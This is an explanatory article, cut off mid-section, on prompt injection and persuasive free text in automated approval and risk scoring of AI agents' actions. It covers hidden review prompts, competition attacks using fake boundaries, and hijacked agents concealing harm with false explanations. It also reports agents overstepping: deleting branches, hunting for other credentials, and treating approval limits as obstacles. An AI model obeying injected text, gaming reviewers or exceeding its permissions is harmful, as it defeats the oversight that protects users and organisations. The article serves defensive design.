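# Untrusted text and prompt injection in the automated approval and risk scoring of AI agents' actions

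## What is an automated approval pipeline, and where does untrusted text enter it?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are software functions that send an email, run a command, edit a file or pay a bill. The model writes a tool call, which names a function and fills in its arguments, and ordinary software then runs the call. Since a wrong call can delete data or send money to the wrong account, developers commonly add a check before the call runs. In the simplest arrangement, a person reads each request and approves or refuses it. That is slow, and people read less closely as the requests pile up, so developers have begun to hand much of the checking to software.

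An approval pipeline is the software that decides whether a proposed action runs at once, waits for one or more approvers, or is refused. An action's approval requirement is the approval it needs before it can run. This ranges from none to one or two approvers, and the strictest setting is outright refusal. The pipeline bases its decision on typed fields and free text. A typed field, such as an amount or an account number, can hold only values of a fixed kind. Free text is any field whose wording its author chooses. Agents and users attach a lot of it to the actions they want approved, including reasons, summaries, descriptions and assurances that somebody has already said yes. Free text is untrusted content when its author has no authority over the decision, which is often the case. A sound pipeline treats untrusted content as a claim, never as an instruction or a fact.

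### One invoice, from request to log

Suppose a company lets an agent handle its supplier invoices. The agent asks to pay a 4,800-euro invoice from a supplier whose bank details changed three days ago. Under the company's rules, payments up to 1,000 euros run automatically and those up to 10,000 need one approver, but any payment to a payee whose bank details changed within the last 30 days needs two. The request includes a justification, the free text in which an agent or user argues for an action. According to this one, the payment is urgent and the finance director has already agreed.

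The pipeline starts with the proposed tool call and its justification. Here, the call contains the payee, the amount and the account number. Requests in deployed systems are similar. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. When a command must exceed those limits, the software sends an approval request. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists the request's fields, including the command, the folder in which it would run, and an optional written reason.

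Next, code or a model gives the action a risk score, which is a number or grade for the harm the action could do. The pipeline uses this score to set the approval requirement. For the invoice, code is enough because the amount is in the call and the date of the last change to the bank details is in the supplier records. A shell command is harder to grade by formula. In the version of the Codex code reproduced in docs.rs' *codex-protocol 0.63.0*, an approval request could include a model's risk assessment. Codex's automatic review now uses four risk levels, from low to critical.

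A rule then turns the grade into a requirement. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the rule for Codex: low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed where policy allows, high-risk actions need enough authorization from the user and no deny rule against them, and policy denies critical-risk actions. Two rules apply to the invoice. The amount requires one approver and the recent change of bank details requires two. The stricter rule governs, so the payment needs two approvers. Neither rule depends on urgency or on the finance director. The stricter result also governs in OpenAI's *Hooks*, which covers scripts that an organisation can attach to approval requests. Each script can allow the request, deny it or leave it to the normal prompt, and a single denial overrides any number of allowances. GitHub similarly lets developers allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user.

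A rule alone can then make the decision, as with payments under 1,000 euros, or a person or a reviewer model can make it. A reviewer model is a language model that approves or denies another agent's proposed actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes software that sends the approval request to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. The reviewer returns a decision with a rationale, and after a denial the main agent has to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. Microsoft's product for building agents, Copilot Studio, includes a similar feature called "AI approvals". According to Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals*, it evaluates a request against an organisation's business rules and returns "Approved" or "Rejected" with a rationale. Microsoft illustrated the launch with an AI invoice approver, so the example here is realistic. Organisations can also combine AI and human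 stages in one workflow, which Microsoft recommends for automating routine requests while keeping people on the complex ones.

Finally, the software either runs the action or blocks it, and records the outcome. A Codex command ends with the status completed, failed or declined. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists user prompts, approval decisions and tool results among the events that Codex can export to a company's logs. If the automatic reviewer's session fails or times out, or the software cannot parse the reviewer's answer, the action stays blocked.

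Few actions go through every stage of the pipeline. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer model approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. These proportions depend on where an organisation sets the limits of its sandbox. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts actions in a similar way in its "auto mode". According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it allows tools that cannot modify anything and edits to files inside the project without review, and sends all other actions to a reviewer model.

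Sorting actions by potential damage is sensible, but it lets agents read almost freely, and reading exposes them to text written by other people. For instance, OpenAI's internal rules let Codex view pull requests (proposed code changes, each with a description by whoever submitted it) without any approval. Reading cannot move money, but text the agent reads can later appear in a justification.

### Where free text enters

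| Free text | Who writes it | Who else can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The agent, or the user who makes the request | Anyone whose text the agent has read, such as the supplier who sent the invoice |
| Description of a tool call | The agent | The same people |
| Plan summary | The agent, before it starts work | The user, and the authors of files the agent consulted while planning |
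| Retry reason | The agent or its software, after a first attempt fails | Whoever controls the error message that the failed attempt produced |
| Tool result | The tool, which often passes on text from elsewhere | The authors of the web page, email, file or database entry |
| Tool description from an outside server | The operator of that server | Anyone who can alter the server's code |
| Attachment | The supplier, customer or employee who sends it | Anyone who edits the file on its way |
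| Change description in code review | The developer or agent that proposes the change | Authors of any bug report or comment that the description draws on |
| Statement by an applicant or claimant | The person who wants a favourable decision | Advisers, or a chatbot that helped with the draft |

Agents justify their requests because developers ask them to. OpenAI instructed its Codex agent to add a one-sentence explanation whenever it requested wider permissions, according to the code change *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead (#7750)*. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* describes the planning mode of Cortex Code, the data company's coding agent, where the approval request contains the agent's proposed plan and, optionally, an additional approval question from the agent. The agent seeking approval may thus word the question that the approver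 answers.

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard under which a server offers tools and describes them to the agent's software, the client. A server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and a client may skip the confirmation prompt for a tool marked read-only. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification tells clients to treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A later post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog acknowledges that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. The same post reports that most clients in practice treat a server as trusted once it is installed and draw no finer distinction. Although the marks are only true-or-false values, an outsider can fill them in falsely, just as an outsider can write a false sentence. Codex always requires approval for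 calls to a tool marked destructive, even when the server also marks it as read-only.

When a pipeline reads attachments and claimants' statements, much of its input comes from the person who stands to gain. In Microsoft's training exercise *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)*, the AI stage receives the company's reimbursement policy, a date, an amount, a category, a reason and a receipt. The employee who wants the money back supplies the reason and the receipt. Cloud Wars quotes an example rule for the same product, under which the model rejects expense reports above 1,000 dollars that lack pre-approval from someone "classified as a manager in the system". The rule works if the pipeline checks for pre-approval in a record that the manager created, but if it accepts a line in the claimant's own statement, the claimant can satisfy the rule by writing that line. The finance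 director's supposed agreement to the 4,800-euro payment is a line of this kind.

Whether to trust a field depends on who writes it, not on its name. OpenAI's rule files for Codex also have a field called "justification", where an administrator notes why a rule allows a certain command. It is free text like the agent's justification, but the person who sets the rule writes it, so there is no reason to discount it.

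### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is untrusted text that a language model takes as an instruction, although the text's author has no authority to instruct the model. The term dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which a website passes a visitor's input to its database and the database executes part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model receives the developer's instructions and the outside content as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the two.

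Injection is direct when the attacker types the instruction into the model's own input field. It is indirect when the instruction arrives inside something the model has to read, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives web pages, documents, emails and tickets as the usual carriers. David C's example of the indirect kind is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV, the model follows it, and the candidate gets a favourable score. The recruiter may never notice, since, as OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* points out, the text need not be visible to a human for the model to process it. (OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses.)

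An indirect injection can target more than one part of an approval pipeline. Text in the supplier's invoice might steer the agent into proposing a payment, or it might reach the model that grades or reviews the payment, if that model reads attachments. Developers try to guard against this with instructions. In an example system for reviewing code, OpenAI tells its specialist agents to treat text from the repository as evidence and never as instructions, while ordinary Python code enforces the approvals. The Python code is the stronger safeguard, because the instruction is just more text for the model to weigh. David C counts this kind of instruction among the measures that make an attack harder without ruling it out.

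The claim that the finance director agreed, though, is a factual claim that may be false, not an injection, because it contains no instruction. A filter that caught every injection would let it through, and a model that treated it as true might waive the requirement for a second approver.

### Why the agent's own words are untrusted

It may seem odd to distrust the company's own agent, which works for the company and has no stake in the supplier's bank account. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent may take a dangerous action, and malice is needed for none of the first three:

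1. Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve.
2. Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
3. Prompt injection: instructions in a file, web page or tool result divert the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
4. A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

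When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was its reviewer model, Anthropic wrote that it did not see the fourth in practice, though it tests every model for it. Most of the cases it cites from its incident log are of the overeager kind. One agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction. Another hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A third, asked to cancel a user's job on a computing cluster, tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to someone else.

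An agent in any of these states can write a fluent justification, and an overeager or mistaken agent would do so without intending to deceive. Trębacz and colleagues trace part of the problem to training: developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The Codex instructions that asked for a one-sentence explanation created similar pressure, because they also told the agent not to let the sandbox or the approval settings deter it from attempting the task. Such an agent's explanation may well be accurate, but it is not a substitute for inspecting the action itself.

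Untrusted text can also enter when an agent repeats it. David C cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that has just read a supplier's email would have no say over the payment, because the supplier has none. Authorship is even harder to trace when agents hand work to each other. Anthropic runs a check whenever one Claude Code agent delegates to another, because the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so whatever the first agent asked for looks fully authorised.

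The agent's sentence about the finance director could have several origins. The director may have agreed. The agent may have found the director's approval of a different invoice from the same supplier and mistaken it for approval of this one. It may have copied the claim in good faith from the supplier's covering email. Or it may have written the sentence because requests with a named approver tend to go through. The wording could be identical in all four cases, so to find out which it was, someone has to ask the director or look for an approval entered under the director's own login.

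## How can text in a request change the decision?

Suppose the company with the 4,800-euro invoice drops its fixed rules and lets a reviewer model set the approval requirement. The model sees the payment, the supplier's record and the justification. It should still require two approvers, because the supplier's bank details changed three days ago. Free text can weaken that requirement in five ways, and a measure that stops one may not stop the others.

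| Mechanism | What happens to the invoice payment |
|---|---|
| The model follows the text as an instruction | A sentence in the supplier's invoice tells the model to approve, and it approves |
| The model accepts a false claim | It counts the finance director's supposed agreement as one of the two approvals |
| The text feeds a score | A formula lowers the risk score because the justification resembles those of earlier, harmless payments |
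| Software or the model mistakes the text for another field or speaker | Part of the justification passes for an entry by the finance director |
| Long text pushes the evidence out of view | The date of the bank change falls outside the part of the request that the model reads, or reads closely |

### Following the text as an instruction

Before a language model runs, software joins the developer's instructions, the payment data and the invoice text into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes each next token from all the earlier ones. Special tokens can mark where the developer's part ends and the invoice begins, but the model has only learned in training what these marks usually mean, and they do not stop the invoice text from influencing the output. In their survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call the lack of a reliable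 boundary a basic weakness of current models.

A model trained to ignore the invoice altogether would be useless as a reviewer, because an invoice for the wrong amount should change the decision. The model has to use the information in the text without following any instructions in it, and a single sentence can contain both.

Academic peer review is a well-documented real-world case. It resembles an approval pipeline because an author submits text, reviewers score it, and the scores help decide whether a conference accepts the paper. Some reviewers now have a language model write the review. In July 2025, after a report in Nikkei Asia, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv that contained instructions, hidden from human readers, asking a model for a favourable review. Lin treats 18 as a lower bound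 because authors could include such text during review and delete it before posting the paper on arXiv.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using language models. Lin rejects that defence because a neutral trap would not need to favour the author. The organisers of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made the same distinction in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). They consider hidden text meant to obtain a good review scientific misconduct, but accept hidden text meant only to detect the use of a model.

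The effect of injected text depends heavily on the model. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 ICLR 2024 papers. The models saw each paper in three versions: unchanged, with an added request for a good review, and with an added request for a bad one. GPT-5-mini gave accepting scores to 54% of the unchanged papers, 100% of those with the favourable request and 0% of those with the unfavourable one. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 94% of the unchanged papers, which left little room for the favourable request to raise the rate, but the unfavourable request cut it to 0%. DeepSeek-R1 70B's rate barely changed (6%, 5% and 5%), but it was a poor reviewer, since 70% of its ratings were values that the review form does not allow.

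Other tests found smaller effects. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports that some of the hidden instructions found in real manuscripts had no clear effect on GPT-4o, but the trial used two papers, and GPT-4o already gave both an average of 8 or more without hidden text. Across 1,441 papers, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) measured an average rise of about 0.35 points, to 7.21. When a cut-off decides the outcome, a small rise matters only to papers just below it, so the average doesn't show how many decisions change. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counted the papers that crossed the cut-off. Across 12 models and 898 papers, a simple hidden instruction lifted a substantial fraction of low-scoring papers to acceptance-level ratings, with sharp differences between model families.

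Conference organisers have since used the same weakness for enforcement. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the ICML 2026 team hid text in every submitted paper to expose reviewers who let a model write their reviews. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference detected 506 reviewers who had used a model after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers as a penalty. Such a trap works only if ordinary models still act on text inside a document when people use them outside experiments.

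### Delimiters, source marking and instruction ranking

Developers have three common ways to strengthen the boundary between instructions and data. Delimiters are markers that software places around untrusted content, usually with an instruction to treat everything between them as data. Source marking, also called spotlighting, alters the untrusted text itself, for example by putting a symbol between its words, so that the model gets a signal of the source at every point. In instruction ranking, the developer trains the model on many conflicts between instructions, rewarding it for putting the developer's above the user's, and the user's above any in a tool result.

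All of these measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the invoice, but none can guarantee the result, because the invoice is still part of the input that produces the decision. An outsider can also imitate delimiters. Software can remove known markers from the incoming text or choose unpredictable ones, but the model may still respond to text that merely looks like a boundary. The measures are difficult to compare by their published results, and Syed and colleagues warn against directly comparing results for defences at different layers.

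Defences also tend to score best against attacks that their designers already knew. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, which found that attackers can easily get past some defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% by adapting to them. Dziemian and colleagues therefore collected new attacks from people instead of reusing an old list.

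### The public competition

The company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and offered $40,000 in prizes. In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking a mailbox for urgent messages, and the participant controlled part of one outside source that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer met certain criteria, which always included giving the user no sign of the manipulation. Code checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

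The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Agents that call tools, as the invoice agent does, were the easiest to hijack, with a success rate of 4.8%, followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

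In some respects the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had the vendors' separate safety filters switched off. But the success rates include every failed attempt by every beginner, while a real attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

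Training makes a large difference to how well a model resists prompt injection. Models with similar scores on a hard science test differed widely in how often attacks succeeded, and Dziemian and colleagues attributed this to the model family and its training more than to general ability. Opus 4.5 was both capable and the most resistant, which counts against Keuper's suggestion that models which follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically against prompt injection, did less well than Opus 4.5. Of the replayed attacks, 217 had originally succeeded against SecAlign-70B, compared with 44 against Opus 4.5. Between 44% and 81% of those 44 attacks worked on each of the other models tested.

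In some scenarios, the agent also had to give the user a false explanation of what it had done, such as presenting a destructive command it had run as maintenance recommended in the project's own documentation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its final answer met all the grading criteria about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Opus 4.5. These percentages combine concealment with false explanation, so they don't measure how often the explanation alone would have convinced anyone. They do show that a hijacked agent can often give an innocent-looking account of a harmful act. In the invoice case, the reviewer model might receive only a polite, plausible justification written by the company's own agent, without the injected instruction from the supplier's email.

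### Accepting a false claim

Even if a developer solved prompt injection completely, so that the reviewer model never followed an outside instruction, the model would still have to decide how much weight to give the sentence about the finance director. That sentence contains no instruction for a detector to find. The model would correctly treat it as data, and it is highly relevant data, because the director's agreement should count if it was really given.

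Injection and persuasion need different remedies. A developer can address injection with one general rule that no outside text has the authority to give instructions. Persuasion depends on claims, and no general rule can determine which claims are true, so the reviewer has to check each one against a record that the requester cannot write to, or leave it out of the decision.

Several recent studies isolate this effect by changing only the accompanying text. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) reversed old fixes for known security flaws, so that each proposed code change would bring a flaw back. They wrote 15 kinds of description for these changes and asked eight review agents to approve or reject each change. They kept only the 1,062 cases in which at least one of two small models had wrongly approved the change, so the rejection rates describe hard cases.

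Claims of earlier approval were among the most effective at getting flawed changes accepted. Some of the weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the flawed changes that came with such claims. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 kept high rejection rates, but even GLM-5 did worst on this kind of description. When the same code came with a different description, GLM-5 rejected more than 80% of the changes it had accepted with a claim of earlier approval. Agents were much better at catching false claims that they could check against the code, such as a mention of new tests when the change contained none. Melo and colleagues conclude that the difference depends on whether agents can verify the claim. A reviewer cannot verify the finance director's claimed agreement from the request alone.

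The strongest agents resisted in different ways. GPT-5.5 investigated more than the others and rejected many changes because the description did not match the code, though it rarely identified them as attacks. In about a quarter of its reviews, Opus 4.7 described the justification as fabricated or the change as attempted manipulation.

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, put a similar question to six models. They asked each model to look for vulnerabilities in 247 files with a known flaw and 250 repaired ones, under five framings. The table compares a neutral request with one asserting that the file was free of the type of flaw in question.

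| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral | Flawed files flagged, told "secure" | Repaired files flagged, neutral | Repaired files flagged, told "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
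| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The columns for repaired files suggest that GPT-4o-mini's fall reflects a change in how readily it raised an alarm rather than a loss of skill. It flagged almost every file, good or bad, under the neutral request and almost none under the reassuring one, so it showed little ability to tell the files apart in either case. A study by Shahriar and colleagues, summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), found much the same in eight models. This is a serious fault in an approval pipeline, because a reviewer that a reassuring sentence can switch from caution to approval adds little protection. However, the framing here was in the request to the model itself, which probably gives it more weight than a sentence in an attachment would have.

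Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two widely used review tools. Blunt claims of authority did not help an attacker and sometimes aroused suspicion, but an attacker who could revise the description got 32 of 33 old flaws approved. Removing the description and other accompanying text restored the rejections in all affected cases, so the text had caused the approvals. However, *Trusting the Tool* cites a study by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models. That study used 100 samples, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it tested comments, whereas other studies varied descriptions.

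An agent's own reasoning can sway a model in the same way. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes tests on 800 records of agents working on websites. Each record held the agent's actions, screenshots of the results and its written reasoning. The researchers rewrote only the reasoning and asked nine models whether the agent had completed its task. In one record, the agent picked the wrong check-in date for a hotel, and the rewritten reasoning claimed it had picked the right one. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its verdict from failure to success, although the action and the screenshots contradicted the claim.

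False claims of progress had the largest effect. With GPT-4o or GLM-4.1V as the judge, they raised the share of failed tasks passed as successes by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident tone, with no new claims, added 5 to 10 points. Models with stronger visual reasoning were misled less, apparently because they relied more on the screenshots.

Warning the judge not to trust the reasoning helped only in part, cutting the rise caused by false claims of progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. When judges became more resistant, they often recognised fewer real successes. *Trusting the Tool* reports a related result for code review from a study called ALIBI, where keeping unverifiable comments away from the model protected it better than telling it to distrust them. The models in *Gaming the Judge* are older than those in *SEVRA-BENCH*,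 and the best of the newer ones probably do better. Still, GPT-5.5 approved some flawed changes when the description gave a coherent account of ordinary engineering work.

### Text as an ingredient of a score

Wording can change a risk score even when no language model makes the decision. Some scoring software turns each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar wording and subject have embeddings that are close together. The software usually measures the closeness of two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which approaches 1 as their directions align. SIEVE, discussed in the next section, uses similarity to score risk.

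For the invoice, imagine this formula:

risk score = points from typed fields − 10 × similarity to justifications approved in the past

Suppose that a payment scores 65 points for its amount and a recent change of bank details, and that the company requires two approvers at 60 points or more. If similarity has a weight of 10, a justification with a similarity of 0.8 takes off 8 points, which lowers the score to 57, so one approver is enough. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, so the text can take off at most 10 points. It can therefore remove the need for a second approver only when the typed fields give a payment between 60 and just under 70 points. A larger weight would widen this range.

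Wording can lower a request's risk score even when nobody follows an instruction or believes a lie. An honest clerk who writes in the usual style gets the same reduction as a fraudster who copies it. A classifier trained on past decisions can develop the same weakness even if nobody wrote it into a formula. If requests that named a senior approver usually went through, the classifier may learn to treat a name as a sign of lower risk, and requesters may learn to include one.

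Similarity in wording is also a poor guide to whether two texts would have the same effect. Dziemian and colleagues compared the successful attacks in their competition by cosine similarity and found a group of 63 with an average similarity of 0.92. These near-identical texts caused many different harmful actions across 21 scenarios. A score based on the wording of the justification could likewise rate a routine payment and a diverted one as nearly the same.

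### Text mistaken for another field or speaker

Software often builds a request by pasting several values into one block of text, which another program later splits at certain characters or headings. If the justification happens to contain one of these, the second program may split the text in the wrong place. On the invoice, the end of the justification could end up in the field for existing approvals. Even a correctly written rule that reads only typed fields would then treat the wrongly placed text as the finance director's approval.

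Ordinary programming can prevent this, much as it prevents SQL injection. The software keeps each value in a separate field from start to finish, uses a format in which content cannot be mistaken for structure, and rejects any request that does not fit the format. It can also accept approval entries only from the director's own login.

The problem is harder to remove once all the fields reach a language model. Even if the software has kept them apart, the model receives them as one sequence and can mistake an imitation boundary for a real one. In the competition, 4.0% of the 56,603 attempts that used imitation boundaries succeeded, as did 3.7% of the 56,909 that included invented messages from the user or the assistant, compared with 3.2% of attempts overall. Most attempts combined about four techniques, so these rates don't isolate the effect of any one technique. In the replayed attacks,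 however, both techniques were among the three that transferred best to other models, with success rates of around 30%.

A person and a model can receive different content from the same file. The hidden text in the 2025 manuscripts relied on this, because a person saw the page while the model received text that software had extracted from the file. Keuper found that several common tools extracted text that no human reader would see, while tools that worked from an image of the page left it out. Lin proposes that journals extract the text both ways and compare the results. A company could do the same with supplier invoices before a model or a person reviews them.

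### Evidence pushed out of view

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and developers often set a lower limit to save money. When a request exceeds the limit, some software cuts off the end. If the supplier's record comes after the justification, a long enough justification removes the date of the bank change from the model's input. The model then requires one approver, which is the correct decision based on the information it has.

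Evidence can also fail to affect the decision even though it is still in the input. Melo and colleagues tested a mild form of this with descriptions that listed about ten harmless modifications, when the change contained only deletions that affected security. Most agents still performed well because they could compare the list with the files. GPT-5.4-nano checked which files had changed about three times as often as it did when the description cited an expert's assessment. Grok Code Fast, which did not make the comparison, rejected only 15% of the flawed changes. The descriptions made the change seem larger without adding to its length, so the experiment does not show what happens when the evidence is buried in a long document.

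Truncation, at least, is simple to fix. The software can put the typed fields first, limit the length of the justification, and hold any request that still does not fit. For the invoice, the amount, the account number and the date of the bank change take up only a few dozen tokens, so the software does not need to drop any of them to make room for a long justification.

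## What may a risk score and an approval rule read?

Free text can weaken a decision only if it is an input to that decision. The 4,800-euro invoice doesn't require any, because the tool call and the supplier record are enough to determine that the payment needs two approvers. A company can therefore base its rules and scores on such data and exclude the justification.

### Non-interference

Computer-security researchers use the term non-interference for systems in which one party's input has no effect on what happens elsewhere. In an approval pipeline, it means that changing the untrusted text, with all else fixed, never changes the decision. Let x be the proposed action, c the verified context, t the untrusted text and D the decision. The pipeline has the property if, for every x and c,

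D(x, c, t) = D(x, c, t′) for all texts t and t′

For the invoice, x is a payment of 4,800 euros to a particular account. The context c contains the supplier record, including the date of its last change, and any approvals people entered under their own logins. The text t contains the justification, the covering email and the wording of the invoice. The payment needs two approvers whether t is empty, contains a claim that the finance director agreed, or contains an instruction for a model to approve.

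The surest way to get this property is to write the decision as a function of x and c alone. A programmer can then check which fields the code uses instead of guessing how it would respond to untested text.

The definition holds x fixed, so it doesn't rule out untrusted text changing which action the agent proposes. An instruction in the supplier's email may still lead the agent to propose a payment to a different account. That payment is a new x, and the rules apply to it as they would to any other. If payments under 1,000 euros run automatically, a hijacked agent can send 900 euros to the wrong account without any text reaching the decision. Non-interference prevents the attacker's text from also influencing the approval step, but stopping harmful payments still depends on good rules.

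The definition also depends on c containing only what it is supposed to contain. If part of the justification ends up in the typed field for existing approvals, whoever wrote the justification controls a fact that the rules rely on. An entry belongs in c only if neither the requester nor anyone whose text the agent has read could have written it.

Ignoring untrusted text means sometimes ignoring true statements. If the director really did agree to a payment, the pipeline ignores her agreement until she enters it herself, which takes one login. Other decisions, such as whether a customer's complaint merits a refund, depend on what the text means and need a different design.

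### The escalate-only rule

Strict non-interference also discards warnings. An invoice that contains an instruction to a language model is suspicious, and a company might reasonably want a closer look at it. An escalate-only rule allows this: untrusted text may raise the approval requirement but never lower it. Number the requirements from 0 to 3, for no approver, one approver, two approvers and refusal. Then

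requirement = max(R(x, c), T(t))

where R is what the rules demand and T is what a text detector adds. The detector can be a list of phrases, a trained classifier or a language model.

| Text accompanying the invoice | Rules demand | Detector adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary justification | Two approvers | Nothing | Two approvers |
| A claim that the director has agreed | Two approvers | One approver | Two approvers |
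| An instruction to a model, which the detector catches | Two approvers | Refusal | Refused |
| An instruction to a model, which the detector misses | Two approvers | Nothing | Two approvers |

The requirement is the larger of the two numbers, so the text cannot lower it below the number set by the rules, however bad the detector is. A company can therefore use a language model as the detector, despite such models' weaknesses, because a fooled detector can at worst add nothing. The scoring formula in the previous section had no such floor. It subtracted 8 points for a familiar-sounding justification, which removed an approver.

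The obvious objection is that anyone who can write text can now create work for the approvers. Suppose a company receives 400 invoices a day, of which 30 need approval under the rules. If someone sends 200 small invoices whose wording triggers the detector, the approvers have 230 requests to read. They will read each one less closely, including any real fraud among the original 30, even though the formal approval requirement has not been lowered.

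One defense against flooding is to limit the rate at which any one sender can cause escalations. The software has to count escalations by authenticated identity, because a sender can easily change the name written in an invoice. It also has to hold requests above the limit or return them to the sender. If it released them without review, a sender could get payments through by exceeding the limit.

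Another option is to keep separate queues. Security staff review requests that only the detector has escalated, while the finance team reviews those that need approval under the rules. The 4,800-euro payment belongs in the finance queue, however the detector scores its wording. A company can also let the detector add at most one or two approvers, so that an outsider can delay a payment but can't get it refused.

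These measures limit a flood but do not prevent it. Honest suppliers whose invoices set off the detector will wait longer, and a flood from many senders gets round a per-sender limit. A company that cannot staff the second queue is probably better off with strict non-interference, which gives outsiders no influence in either direction.

### What a score may use

A good deal is left once the text is gone.

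| Input | Where the software gets it | For the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The name of the function in the call | A bank payment |
| Amount | A typed argument of the call | 4,800 euros |
| Target | A typed argument, compared with the company's records | The account number, which matches the supplier record |
| Reversibility | A table that the company maintains for each tool | Hard to recall once the bank has sent it |
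| Data leaving the company | The destination of the call and the labels on the data it carries | Only the payment details |
| Facts that trusted code fetches | Databases and logs that the agent cannot alter | Bank details changed three days ago; no approvals entered yet |

The amount and the account number can be trusted, even though the agent chooses them, because the software uses them to make the payment. If the agent writes 480 euros instead of 4,800, the supplier receives 480 euros. The agent can choose a bad amount, but it cannot misstate the amount it is asking to pay. The justification cannot be trusted in the same way, because it does not determine what the software pays and the agent can write anything in it.

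Software that checks the arguments of each call separately can still miss a large payment split into smaller ones. Five payments of 960 euros also come to 4,800, and each is under the limit for automatic payment. With this supplier, the recent bank change would still send each payment to two approvers, but with any other supplier all five would go through without review. The score therefore needs a running total for each payee, which trusted code can keep.

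The tool's name is a cruder input. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking agents' actions, gives each tool a fixed risk score between 0 and 1. Reading a file gets 0.1, sending an email 0.5, sharing a file 0.7, changing a password 0.9 and sending money 1.0. The advantage of fixed scores is that the agent cannot argue for a lower one, but a payment of one euro gets the same score as one of a million. Adding the amount and the target as inputs makes the score finer-grained without letting in any free text.

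A fetched fact is only as reliable as its source. If the invoice agent can edit supplier records, the account number in the record is no more reliable than the justification. In that case, the code should consult a change log that the agent cannot write to. The code should also look up the supplier by a fixed identifier rather than follow a link in the invoice.

### Fields that the agent or a tool server fills in

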